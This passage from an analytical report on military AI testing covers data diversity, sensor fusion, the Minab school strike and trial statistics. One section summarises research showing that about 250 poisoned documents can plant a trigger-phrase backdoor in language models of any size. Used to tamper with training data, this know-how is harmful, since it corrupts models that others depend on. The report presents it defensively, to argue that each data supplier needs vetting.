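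The framework would apply only to platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, not to software for a single program or mission. For autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions to use force, Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to match its tests to the consequences of a mistake and to write procedures for fielding a system again after a major change to its model or data. Section 1501 would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents, which would help testers learn from failures in service.

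The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated December 8, includes the repository of test facilities and the regional test hubs that the subcommittee had proposed. A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

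A weakness of Section 1512 is that the only metrics it prescribes are the times needed to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system, so an office would score better if it cut its evaluations short. The Chief Digital and AI Office would report to Congress every year on its progress toward the 30-day target.

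## Does training on several data sources make a model less brittle?

Tests can reveal brittleness but can't fix it, and the usual remedy is to train the model on data from more sources. In experiments on radar, satellite and medical images, this often works, but a badly chosen source can leave a model worse than before. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, call diverse data critical, along with accurate and relevant data. More variety seems the obvious remedy for the Air Force's target-recognition program, which learned from one sensor and failed on another.

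### Why a second source should help

If every missile launcher in a set of training images stands on concrete and every ordinary truck stands on grass, a network can classify them all correctly from the ground alone, but it will fail when a launcher drives onto grass. If the set also includes images from another base, where the launchers stand on grass and the trucks on concrete, the ground no longer separates launchers from trucks, so the network has to use something that works at both bases, such as the launcher's shape.

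Training on several data sources makes a model less brittle only if the shortcut it would otherwise learn fails somewhere in the training data. For example, a network might identify launchers by the concrete they stand on. Adding images from a second base won't help if launchers stand on concrete there too. Even if they don't, the network may be able to tell the bases apart, perhaps by soil texture, and learn a separate shortcut for each. It could then treat concrete as a sign of a launcher at one base and of a truck at the other.

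### How a second source can backfire

A model trained on data from several sources can learn to use the source as a shortcut. Suppose that 1,000 training images come from sensor A and 900 of them contain a missile. Another 1,000 come from sensor B, and 100 of those contain a missile. Each sensor leaves a signature in its images, such as a pattern of noise. Using only that signature, a network could label every image from A "missile" and every image from B "no missile", and get 1,800 of the 2,000 right, or 90%. If half the images from each sensor contain a missile after deployment, the same rule is right 50% of the time and misses every missile in B's images.

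Whether a network prefers that rule to looking at the object depends on how hard the object is to recognize. Suppose that an object's appearance points to the right answer 80% of the time, under either sensor. An image that looks like a missile then multiplies the odds of a missile by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The sensor sets the starting odds at 9 to 1 for A and 1 to 9 for B. So for an image from B that looks like a missile,

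odds of a missile = 1/9 × 4 = 4/9

and the best guess is still "no missile". Whenever the sensor and the appearance disagree, the sensor wins, so a network that minimizes its training error will ignore the appearance. If appearance were right 95% of the time, it would multiply the odds by 19 and win instead. Shortcuts are therefore most tempting when the real task is hard.

The same arithmetic shows how extra data can do harm. Suppose developers start with images from sensor A alone, half of which contain missiles. Because every image comes from the same sensor, the network can only use appearance to detect missiles, and it finds 80% of them under either sensor. The developers then add images from sensor B, only 10% of which contain missiles. The network learns to answer "no missile" whenever it recognizes B's signature, so it goes from finding 80% of B's missiles to finding none.

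Developers can prevent this by discarding or reweighting images until missiles are equally common in every source, so that the signature alone no longer indicates whether an image contains a missile.

### Radar images of military vehicles

MSTAR, the main public benchmark for recognizing targets in radar images, is an example of training and testing on a single collection. Sandia National Laboratory imaged ten types of military vehicle on flat grassland in the 1990s. Networks trained on images taken at 17° below the horizontal now score about 99% on images taken at 15°.

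Shaya blanked out the middle of each image and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Another network, given only a square around the vehicle, scored 98.5%, so networks don't need the rest of the ground, but they use it anyway. In earlier work that Shaya reviews, removing the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as hiding the vehicle did.

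Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks depend on the ground. They divided each image into the target (T), its radar shadow (S) and the background (B), and gave each region a Shapley value, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory. Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle when it sees only certain regions, with noise in place of the others. Then

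credit for B = ⅓[v(B) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(B,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(B,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(B,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the amount the background adds to the regions already in view, and the weights average these amounts over every order in which the regions could appear. Across eight networks, the background received between 27% and 50% of the credit. The network that relied on it most also had the highest test score.

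The height and moisture of grass affect how brightly it reflects radar, so the grass in an image can reveal the type of vehicle. Each type of vehicle in MSTAR has a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, which is nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomized this ratio, networks relied less on the background, but the large ones still used its texture.

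Images from more places don't necessarily solve the problem. ATRNet-STAR, the set of civilian vehicle images used in Shaya's other experiments, covers five scenes, including a city and a factory. A network given only the background still did 25 times better than chance. The standard split divides the images at random, so the same scenes appear in training and testing, and a network can learn which backgrounds go with which vehicle in each scene.

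ATRNet-STAR also has a harder split, with two scenes for training and three for testing. One training scene has all 40 vehicle types, but the other, on bare soil, has only 11. A network can therefore rule out 29 types just by recognizing bare soil. Using only the background, a network scored 75.6% on the training scenes and 6.9% on the new ones.

Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images and then on the vehicles. On the full MSTAR images, it matched a network first trained on ordinary photographs, but it did better on the frames of ground, at 79.2% against 73.3%. So early training on a large, general collection of radar images made the shortcut stronger. Shaya suspects that SARATR-X learned a lot about terrain from that training, but hasn't tested this.

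### More angles, same amount of data

More sources usually mean more data, so it's hard to know which helps. Shaya separated the two effects by training every network on 230 images of each vehicle, divided equally among one, two or three viewing angles. The table shows the accuracy of several of these networks at 45°, an angle none of them had trained on.

| Training angles | Accuracy at 45° |
| --- | --- |
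| 15° | 41.0% |
| 60° | 49.8% |
| 15° and 60° | 56.9% |
| 30° | 71.0% |
| 30° and 60° | 71.3% |
| 15° and 30° | 63.9% |
| 15°, 30° and 60° | 66.6% |

Shaya concludes that training on more angles doesn't help when the amount of data stays the same, and that accuracy depends mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. Across all tests with a 15° gap, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Adding 15° images to 30° images lowered accuracy because half of the training images then came from an angle farther from the test angle.

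But the network trained at both 15° and 60° did better than either network trained at only one of those angles. Training on two sources, one on each side of an unfamiliar condition, can therefore work better than training on one, at least if neither source works very well alone. Variety might help more often with much more data at each angle, but Shaya didn't test this.

Uneven coverage does the most damage. Shaya's network was trained without steep-angle views of ten vehicle types, and at that angle it mostly misclassified them as one of the other 30. Shaya attributes this to the network treating a steep view as a clue that the vehicle was one of the 30. A network makes the same mistake when it answers "no missile" whenever sensor B took the picture.

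### Satellite images across regions and years

*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a test much closer to intelligence work. A network classifies satellite images from the Functional Map of the World (FMoW) dataset into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training set is already diverse, with about 77,000 images from before 2013 that cover every inhabited region.

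Despite that diversity, the network was less accurate on later images. It classified 59.7% of images correctly when they showed new locations from the same years as the training images, but only 53.0% of images from 2016 onward. The drop was much larger in Africa, where accuracy fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. No other region lost more than 11 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, while average accuracy on the older images fell by less than a point. A test on photographs of wheat gave a similar result. A network trained on European fields correctly found 49.6% of the wheat heads in North America and Australia. When images from those places replaced about a quarter of the European ones, the score rose to 63.3%.

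Africa and Oceania both had few training images, but accuracy on the later images was still 59.1% in Oceania. The researchers suspect that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa changed more over the period. They also checked whether a new satellite sensor, which came into service in 2014, caused the decline. It probably didn't, because accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping when the sensor arrived.

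Special training methods didn't make up for the missing images. The researchers tried three that use labels for the source of each image. One makes the network represent images from different years in similar ways, another penalizes reliance on clues whose meaning varies between years, and the last concentrates on the year with the worst results. All three did slightly worse than ordinary training in the region with the worst results.

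General training on web images has not solved the problem either. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that FMoW is still difficult for methods based on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP did poorly on FMoW at first but improved substantially after training on satellite images.

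Adding a small amount of training data from the place where a model will be used can make it much more accurate there. In another *WILDS* test, a network learned to recognize tumors in tissue slides from three hospitals. It was right 93.2% of the time on more images from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth and 70.3% at a fifth, whose slides looked the most different. Adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on its other slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. The results also show that testing on a single new source is risky, because accuracy fell much less at the fourth hospital than at the fifth.

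### When a second hospital makes diagnosis worse

Medicine also provides the clearest evidence that adding a data source can do harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated four public sets of chest X-rays as four hospitals. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals, divided the patients into the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded accuracy for whichever of these four groups was classified least accurately.

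Adding data from a second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined data to the size of the original set, which removed the benefit of having more data, the share rose to 51%.

The pattern fits the missile example. About 6.8% of the X-rays in one set showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. A network given only the 8 by 8 pixels at the center of an image picked the right hospital out of four 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would have classified correctly, and fell for the others. For most diseases, adding a hospital's data did more harm when the disease was rarer there. It often hurt the detection of pneumonia, which is hard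 to see, but almost always helped the detection of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

Balancing the disease rates helped in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those networks then beat the one trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made 26 networks worse, probably because it meant throwing images away.

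These results concern the group with the lowest accuracy, and average accuracy can rise even when that group's accuracy falls. An earlier study that Compton and colleagues cite found that combining data from two hospitals raised average accuracy. The networks were also weak to begin with. Their median accuracy in the worst group was only 16% for pneumonia, and a better classifier might rely less on the shortcut. The worst group is still the right one for a military buyer to examine, because it might be the missiles that only one sensor can detect.

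Newer work confirms the cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that learned to identify which of four public datasets an X-ray came from almost perfectly. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that the problem could be worse for models trained on both images and written reports, since both may reflect the habits of the hospital that produced them.

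Researchers have also found better ways to combine data from different hospitals. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trained a network on unlabeled X-rays from two sites, then trained it to recognize pneumonia using one site's labels and tested it at a third site. The early training raised its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, by about 0.095 (guessing scores 0.5). Because the early training uses no labels, it can't teach the network that one hospital has more pneumonia than another. This method should suit intelligence agencies, which presumably have far more images than labels.

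The researchers also penalized the network for features that reveal the hospital. This made the hospital harder to identify but didn't reliably improve diagnosis. *HarMoE* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by giving a model specialized components for different X-ray datasets. It reports that such structured training on several sources is useful for building robust models.

### Mixing sources for vision-language models

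Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested mixtures on a much larger scale. They gathered captioned images from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and trained CLIP models on them, using at most 15 million images at a time in most experiments. They then compared the models' accuracy on ordinary photographs with their accuracy on sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions. No source was best at everything. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit kept their accuracy best on objects in unusual positions.

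A model trained on two sources was less robust than one trained on the better source alone. When Nguyen and colleagues took half of the images from Flickr and half from a general crawl of the web, the model's robustness was between those of the two single-source models. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave the same result. As they changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

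Training on the mixture gave a less robust model than training on the best source alone, but a more robust one than training on the worst. An agency that knows the conditions of use should choose the source that suits those conditions, but one that can't predict where it will need a model might reasonably prefer the mixture as insurance. It could estimate the mixture's robustness before training on it, because averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave about the same robustness as training one model on the mixture.

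In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models, including many newer than Nguyen's. In their hardest test, a model must tell city cars from country cars even when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, suggest the wrong answer. They scored each model on the group of images where it did worst. Models trained on more data tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 (1 would be a perfect match), but model size made almost no difference.

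Their results also fit the idea of dilution. Models trained on two merged web collections averaged 57.0%, while those trained on the larger collection alone averaged 62.2%. This is weak evidence, though, because the models also differed in design.

Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on curation, the selection of good examples. They attribute to curation the whole gap between models trained on one curated set, which averaged 78.7%, and models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size, which averaged 54.1%. That seems too strong, because models trained on two other curated sets of roughly the same size averaged 62.8% and 49.7%. Curation can therefore help a great deal or not at all.

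### When there is no second source

An agency may have only a few images of a new launcher, all from one sensor. In C4ISRNET, Angela Sheffield, who manages AI research on nuclear proliferation at the National Nuclear Security Administration, writes that in national security "you go to war with the data you have". Sheffield's program is looking for ways to make up for missing data, including synthetic data and models with built-in knowledge of the subject, but the article gives no results.

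The best recent evidence for synthetic images comes from everyday scenes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, 2025) collected 124 images with misleading details, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. All 15 vision-language models they tested did worse than random guessing on questions about these images. The scores were low partly because Yang and colleagues started from questions that one of the models had already got wrong.

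The researchers then generated ten synthetic images for each misleading detail and trained a model on most of them. Its accuracy on details it hadn't seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, compared with 45.6% after training on the original images alone. The model seems to have learned a general habit of checking the whole scene. But the test covered only about 25 kinds of detail, and the model's performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%.

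Military developers could similarly put a simulated launcher on grass, sand and concrete so that a network doesn't learn to associate it with one background. For radar, Shaya suggests using computer models of vehicles to fill gaps in a reference library, but warns that simulated images still differ from real ones. If every image of a rare launcher were simulated and every image of a truck were real, a network could learn to use that difference to identify the launcher. To prevent this, developers would need to simulate trucks as well.

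Built-in knowledge can help where a known rule covers conditions that are missing from the data. For example, on flat ground an object of height h casts a radar shadow of length

shadow = h / tan θ

where θ is the radar's angle below the horizontal. A truck 3 meters high casts a shadow of about 11 meters at 15° but less than 2 meters at 60°. A network trained only at 15° has no examples of the short shadow, but a developer could build the formula into the model or penalize answers that contradict it. This works only for things experts can write down, and no formula predicts what an enemy's next decoy will look like.

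### Can good sources dilute a bad one?

Adding data sources makes each one a smaller share of the training data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of tampered data hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

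An agency therefore can't rely on adding clean sources to make a poisoned one safe. Each new supplier also gives an attacker another opportunity to introduce poisoned data. If each of ten suppliers independently had a 5% chance of passing on poisoned data, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Souly and colleagues studied language models rather than image classifiers, but an agency that wants more sources should still expect to vet each one.

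### Which sources are worth adding

Data sources are most likely to help when they resemble the conditions of use. For the Air Force program, overhead images would probably have helped far more than oblique images from another sensor. The new images would also have had to include scenes without missiles, in about the same proportion as the old ones. Otherwise the program could have learned to treat an overhead view as a sign of a missile.

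When nobody knows the conditions of use, training on varied sources is more of a precaution. Sources on either side of the likely conditions can help, as the radar angles of 15° and 60° did, but they may reduce accuracy somewhat in conditions the model already handles well. The case for variety is strongest when a new source adds to the total amount of data instead of replacing part of it, and when its quirks are unrelated to the right answer.

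A standard that only required images from two sensors would therefore be too crude. A better one would require every category to appear in similar proportions under each sensor. It would also require the developer to train the model with and without the new source, test both versions on data from a sensor neither had seen, and compare their results for the worst-performing group. None of these experiments used military targets viewed by several different sensors, so the size of the benefit for a missile classifier is still unknown.

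## Does combining sources in use protect against one that fails?

Sensor fusion combines several sources into one judgment while the system is in use. For example, software might compare a satellite photograph, a radar image, an intercepted call and a database entry before it labels a building. A model trained on images from five sensors may still receive only one image for each judgment. The hope is that when one source fails, the others will make up for it. How well this works depends on whether the sources fail for different reasons and how the system handles disagreements between them.

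### How much extra sources help

Suppose that n sensors each estimate the position of the same truck and a system averages their answers. Each sensor's error has variance s², which measures how widely its estimates scatter. Any two sensors' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) shared terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives

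variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With four sensors, the variance falls to 0.25s² when r = 0 but only to 0.625s² when r = 0.5. At that correlation, four sensors reduce the variance as much as about 1.6 independent ones would. Adding more correlated sensors hardly helps, because the variance never falls below rs².

The formula describes ordinary noise in working sensors. If one of the four breaks and reports a position 100 meters off, the average moves by 25 meters, which might be tolerable. Labels are harder to combine, since a building can't be three-quarters barracks and one-quarter school. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

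3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three sources repeat the same record, they are right or wrong together, so the vote is wrong 10% of the time. The vote does no better if only two of them share a record, because those two always form a majority and the third source never changes the result.

Copying is easy to miss in intelligence work. One database may import entries from another, and an analyst may label an image from the database and then cite both. Sources can also fail together without copying. Maven was 60% accurate in 2024 but less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon figures quoted by Air Force Times. Fog affects every camera over a site, so r can rise when a crew most needs a second source.

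### Training a model to survive a bad input

A fusion model can have several inputs and still depend on one. Suppose that two sensors agree perfectly in the training data and the model computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, including w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignore the second sensor. If noise of variance v then corrupts sensor i, the model's average squared error is wᵢ²v. With weights of 1 and 0, the worst case is v. With equal weights, it is v/4. The training data give no reason to prefer the safer model.

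Kim and Ghosh analyzed linear models of this kind in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019), then tried two remedies on neural networks. One was a training objective that balances the damage from corruption in different sources, so that no single source becomes critical. The other was a new layer that combines the sources in a way that resists such corruption. Both made the networks more robust while keeping their accuracy high. Kim and Ghosh left systems with many sources, the kind intelligence agencies use, to later work.

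In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Karren Yang and colleagues trained models to compare their inputs and exclude the one that was inconsistent with the rest. This suits cases where only one source is faulty. If two of three sources share a fault, however, the sound source is the inconsistent one and could be excluded.

### The strike on the Minab school

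On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The Associated Press story in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says there has been no final accounting.

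President Trump first blamed Iran, although Iran isn't known to have Tomahawks. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

Several other sources showed a school. The dates of the building work come partly from a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and partly from a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

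| Source | What it showed | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIA target database | Part of a military compound | Still listed in February 2026 |
| Satellite images | Separate entrances, then walls between the school and the base | 2015 to 2017 |
| Google Earth | An outdoor play area | 2017 |
| Satellite image | Brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings | 2018 |
| US analyst's note | Changes at the site | 2019 |
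| Iranian business listings | A school | Found after the strike |

The analyst wrote the note in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database at the center of the system dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO warned of long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

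The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 should already have shown the soccer pitch. Either nobody looked at the picture closely or nobody compared it with the entry.

Other checks were weak or missing. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. A separate process for vetting target intelligence is optional, and it's unclear whether anyone started it. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm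 official reviewed the site.

### What remains disputed

The main open question is what part AI played. In Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't.

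Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's unreleased investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an "overreliance on AI". Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies people missed.

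In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. The compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, so no AI needed to find it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

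These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. No public evidence shows that a model misidentified the school as a barracks. The error was already in the database. The complaint about AI is that it let people act faster than they could check the information, while they assumed the software was checking it for them. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven ranked or recommended the building, or whether its screens showed how old the database entry was.

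Blame under the laws of war is also disputed. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the damage wasn't an accidental result of striking the base. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission judged the failure to identify the school to be "beyond mere negligence" and to amount to recklessness. The State Department replied that it gives the findings no credibility.

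The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold it until after the midterm elections on November 3, and it doesn't seem to have been published since. Cohen's sources also say that Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still ordering strikes couldn't learn from the interviews.

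### Would a cross-check have caught it?

A program that compared the database entry with a recent satellite image or a public map would very probably have found the conflict. Some targeting experts propose such a check, in which software would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

Simply adding more sensors might not have helped. A real Guard base stood beside the school, so radar and intercepted communications would probably have confirmed that the area was military. A system that pooled all the evidence for the compound could have become more confident in the wrong answer. Combining sources protects against this error only if the building is checked individually, using sources that can distinguish it from its neighbors.

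The table also overstates how many sources disagreed with the database. Google Earth shows satellite images, and the analyst's note was probably based on them too. That leaves about two independent sources: satellite images and listings on the ground.

A majority vote is also the wrong rule when one kind of mistake kills children. A safer rule holds a strike if any source indicates civilians. Suppose that three independent sources each miss a school 10% of the time. A majority vote would miss 2.8% of schools, but the stricter rule would miss only those that all three sources missed, or 0.1%. It would also hold up many legitimate targets. If each source wrongly indicates civilians at 10% of military sites, the share held is

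1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

or about 271 in a list of 1,000. At an hour each, that is 271 hours of work for analysts. This would be a heavy burden on the first day of a war, but a list compiled over decades leaves plenty of time to do it beforehand. Software could repeat the comparison every month and send analysts only the new conflicts.

If commanders had already bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN reported, they might also have bypassed a warning from a cross-check. A cross-check would have protected the school only if a conflict between sources blocked the strike until someone resolved it. The Decoder quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, as saying there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

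### Testing each source's failure

A test bed built around image recognition would almost certainly have left out the Minab case. Testers would have scored Maven on whether it found vehicles or buildings in pictures, and would not have tested the school's database entry. None of the first three tests in NIST's AITE program involves conflicting sources. The evaluation harness that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies want would simulate a degraded network, which resembles losing a source, but its published requirements don't mention a source that still works but is ten years out of date.

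The division of responsibility makes the gap worse. Palantir doesn't consider data accuracy its job, and the DIA maintains the database but doesn't make the software. Each could test its own part thoroughly without anyone testing what happens when the software receives an inaccurate record.

A test bed could do this by running a complete system on cases with known answers, then damaging one source at a time. Testers would remove the source, corrupt it with false or noisy data, and replace it with an older version, while leaving the others unchanged. For each fault they would report

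loss = accuracy with every source intact − accuracy with the fault

Missing, corrupted and outdated data need separate tests because a system can handle one and fail on another. If a sensor stops sending data, the software can detect the gap and rely on the other sources. A corrupted or outdated source leaves no gap. An outdated entry may be especially hard to detect because it is complete and correctly formatted, and was once true.

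Removing one source at a time will miss errors that sources share. If two databases contain the same mistaken entry, the system gives the same wrong answer when either is removed, so the loss is zero each time. Testers therefore have to trace where each source gets its information and damage all sources with a common origin together. A loss of zero can also mean that the system never used the source. Damaging the other sources would reveal this, since the system would then fail even though the unused source had the right answer.

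The number of tests is manageable for software. According to Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Maven is supposed to integrate nine major sensor systems. Testing three faults in each would take 27 runs at one level of severity, and removing every possible pair would take another 36. Testers should report the worst loss as well as the average. If faults in three sources each reduce performance by one percentage point and a fault in a fourth reduces it by 40, the average loss is under 11 points, which doesn't show that one source could cause a disaster.

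Overall accuracy can also hide this problem. Suppose that one site in 500 has changed from military to civilian use since its database entry was written. A system that repeated the database would be right 99.8% of the time but wrong about every site that had changed. The test set therefore needs many such sites, scored separately from the rest. Agencies could build one by pairing old copies of their databases with current images of the same places. They could use entries that are one, five and ten years out of date to see when the system starts to detect the changes. They had reason to try this before Minab, because some American target data on Syria was already 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder.

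The test should record the system's confidence and what it shows the user about its sources, as well as the final label. A good system might be unable to determine whether a building is a school or a barracks, but its confidence should fall when its sources conflict. It should also show the user which sources conflict and, as human analysts are supposed to do under Directive 203, how old each one is.

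Operators also have to take part, at the pace they would face in war. Arquilla estimates that the early campaign hit about 500 targets a day, or one every three minutes. Different people can work on different targets at once, so this isn't the time each one received. Testers could vary the pace and count how many outdated entries the crew catches. They could also run the same crew with the February version of Maven and then with the version that has Palantir's new feature. The comparison would show whether the feature catches outdated entries, and whether people who know it is there stop looking for them themselves.

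## Do test-bed results predict performance in the field?

A test-bed score predicts performance in the field only if the test data resemble what the system will meet on its mission, including how often each kind of case comes up. The developer must also not have trained or tuned the system on those data. Testers need enough trials to reveal the failures that matter, and the system in the field has to be the one they tested. Few tests fully meet all these conditions, so users of a score need to know how wrong it can be when a condition is not met.

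### The Lincoln Laboratory checks

Brown and colleagues advise defense evaluators to make four checks. One is on sampling. A test set should vary the target (its size, color and material), the sensor and the surroundings, and each variation should be about as common in the test as in the field. This matters because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

field accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each w is the share of field cases in one condition, and each a is the accuracy in that condition. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% in fog. It scores 91% on a test where 10% of the images are foggy, but it will be right only 79% of the time in a region where 40% are foggy. Brown and colleagues suggest also scoring subsets of the test separately, since testers may not know how common each condition will be. A commander who knows the local weather could then use those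 scores to estimate the classifier's accuracy there.

When testing on held-out data, evaluators should not only withhold the answers but also vary the test set between rounds and ask developers to predict their score in advance. If the real score is far below the prediction, the model has probably fitted its training data too closely. Developers can predict more accurately if they hold out a whole category during development, such as every image from one sensor, instead of a random tenth of the images.

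Evaluators should also make small changes to the inputs and record how performance falls as the changes grow. Random changes, such as sensor noise, show average robustness, while changes that an optimizer picks to do the most damage show the worst case. Brown and colleagues want both reported even when nobody expects an attack, and they would accept a model that scores slightly lower on clean data if it tolerates larger changes. Adding noise to a recording is easy, but it is hard to know what real situation the noise corresponds to, so they recommend also changing the real scene where possible, such as by having someone repeat a phrase in a noisy room to test a speech system.

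The last check, on data from new conditions, needs a measure of distance from the training data. One option is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x) / P(x)]

where P(x) is how common a condition x is in training and Q(x) is how common it is in the new data. It is zero when the two match. If the new data include something that never appeared in training, P(x) is zero and D is infinite, so the formula can't tell a slightly unfamiliar launcher from a completely unfamiliar one.

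These checks are sensible, but Brown and colleagues illustrate them with invented curves and don't test whether following them improves predictions of field performance.

### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

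(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts had gone perfectly, they would support only a claim that the failure rate was below about 11%.

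The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a share q of field cases is of a kind the testers left out, the system could fail on every one of them, and the most that anyone can conclude is

field failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

If 5% of field cases are of a kind missing from the test bed (q = 5%), 30,000 trials without a failure show only that the field failure rate is at most just over 5%. Three hundred trials of the missing kind would help far more than another million of the kind already run, which would hardly change that limit.

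Trials also have to be independent. Suppose 30,000 video frames come from 30 flights, with 1,000 frames from each. If the correlation between failures on frames from the same flight is 0.1, the frames carry about as much information as

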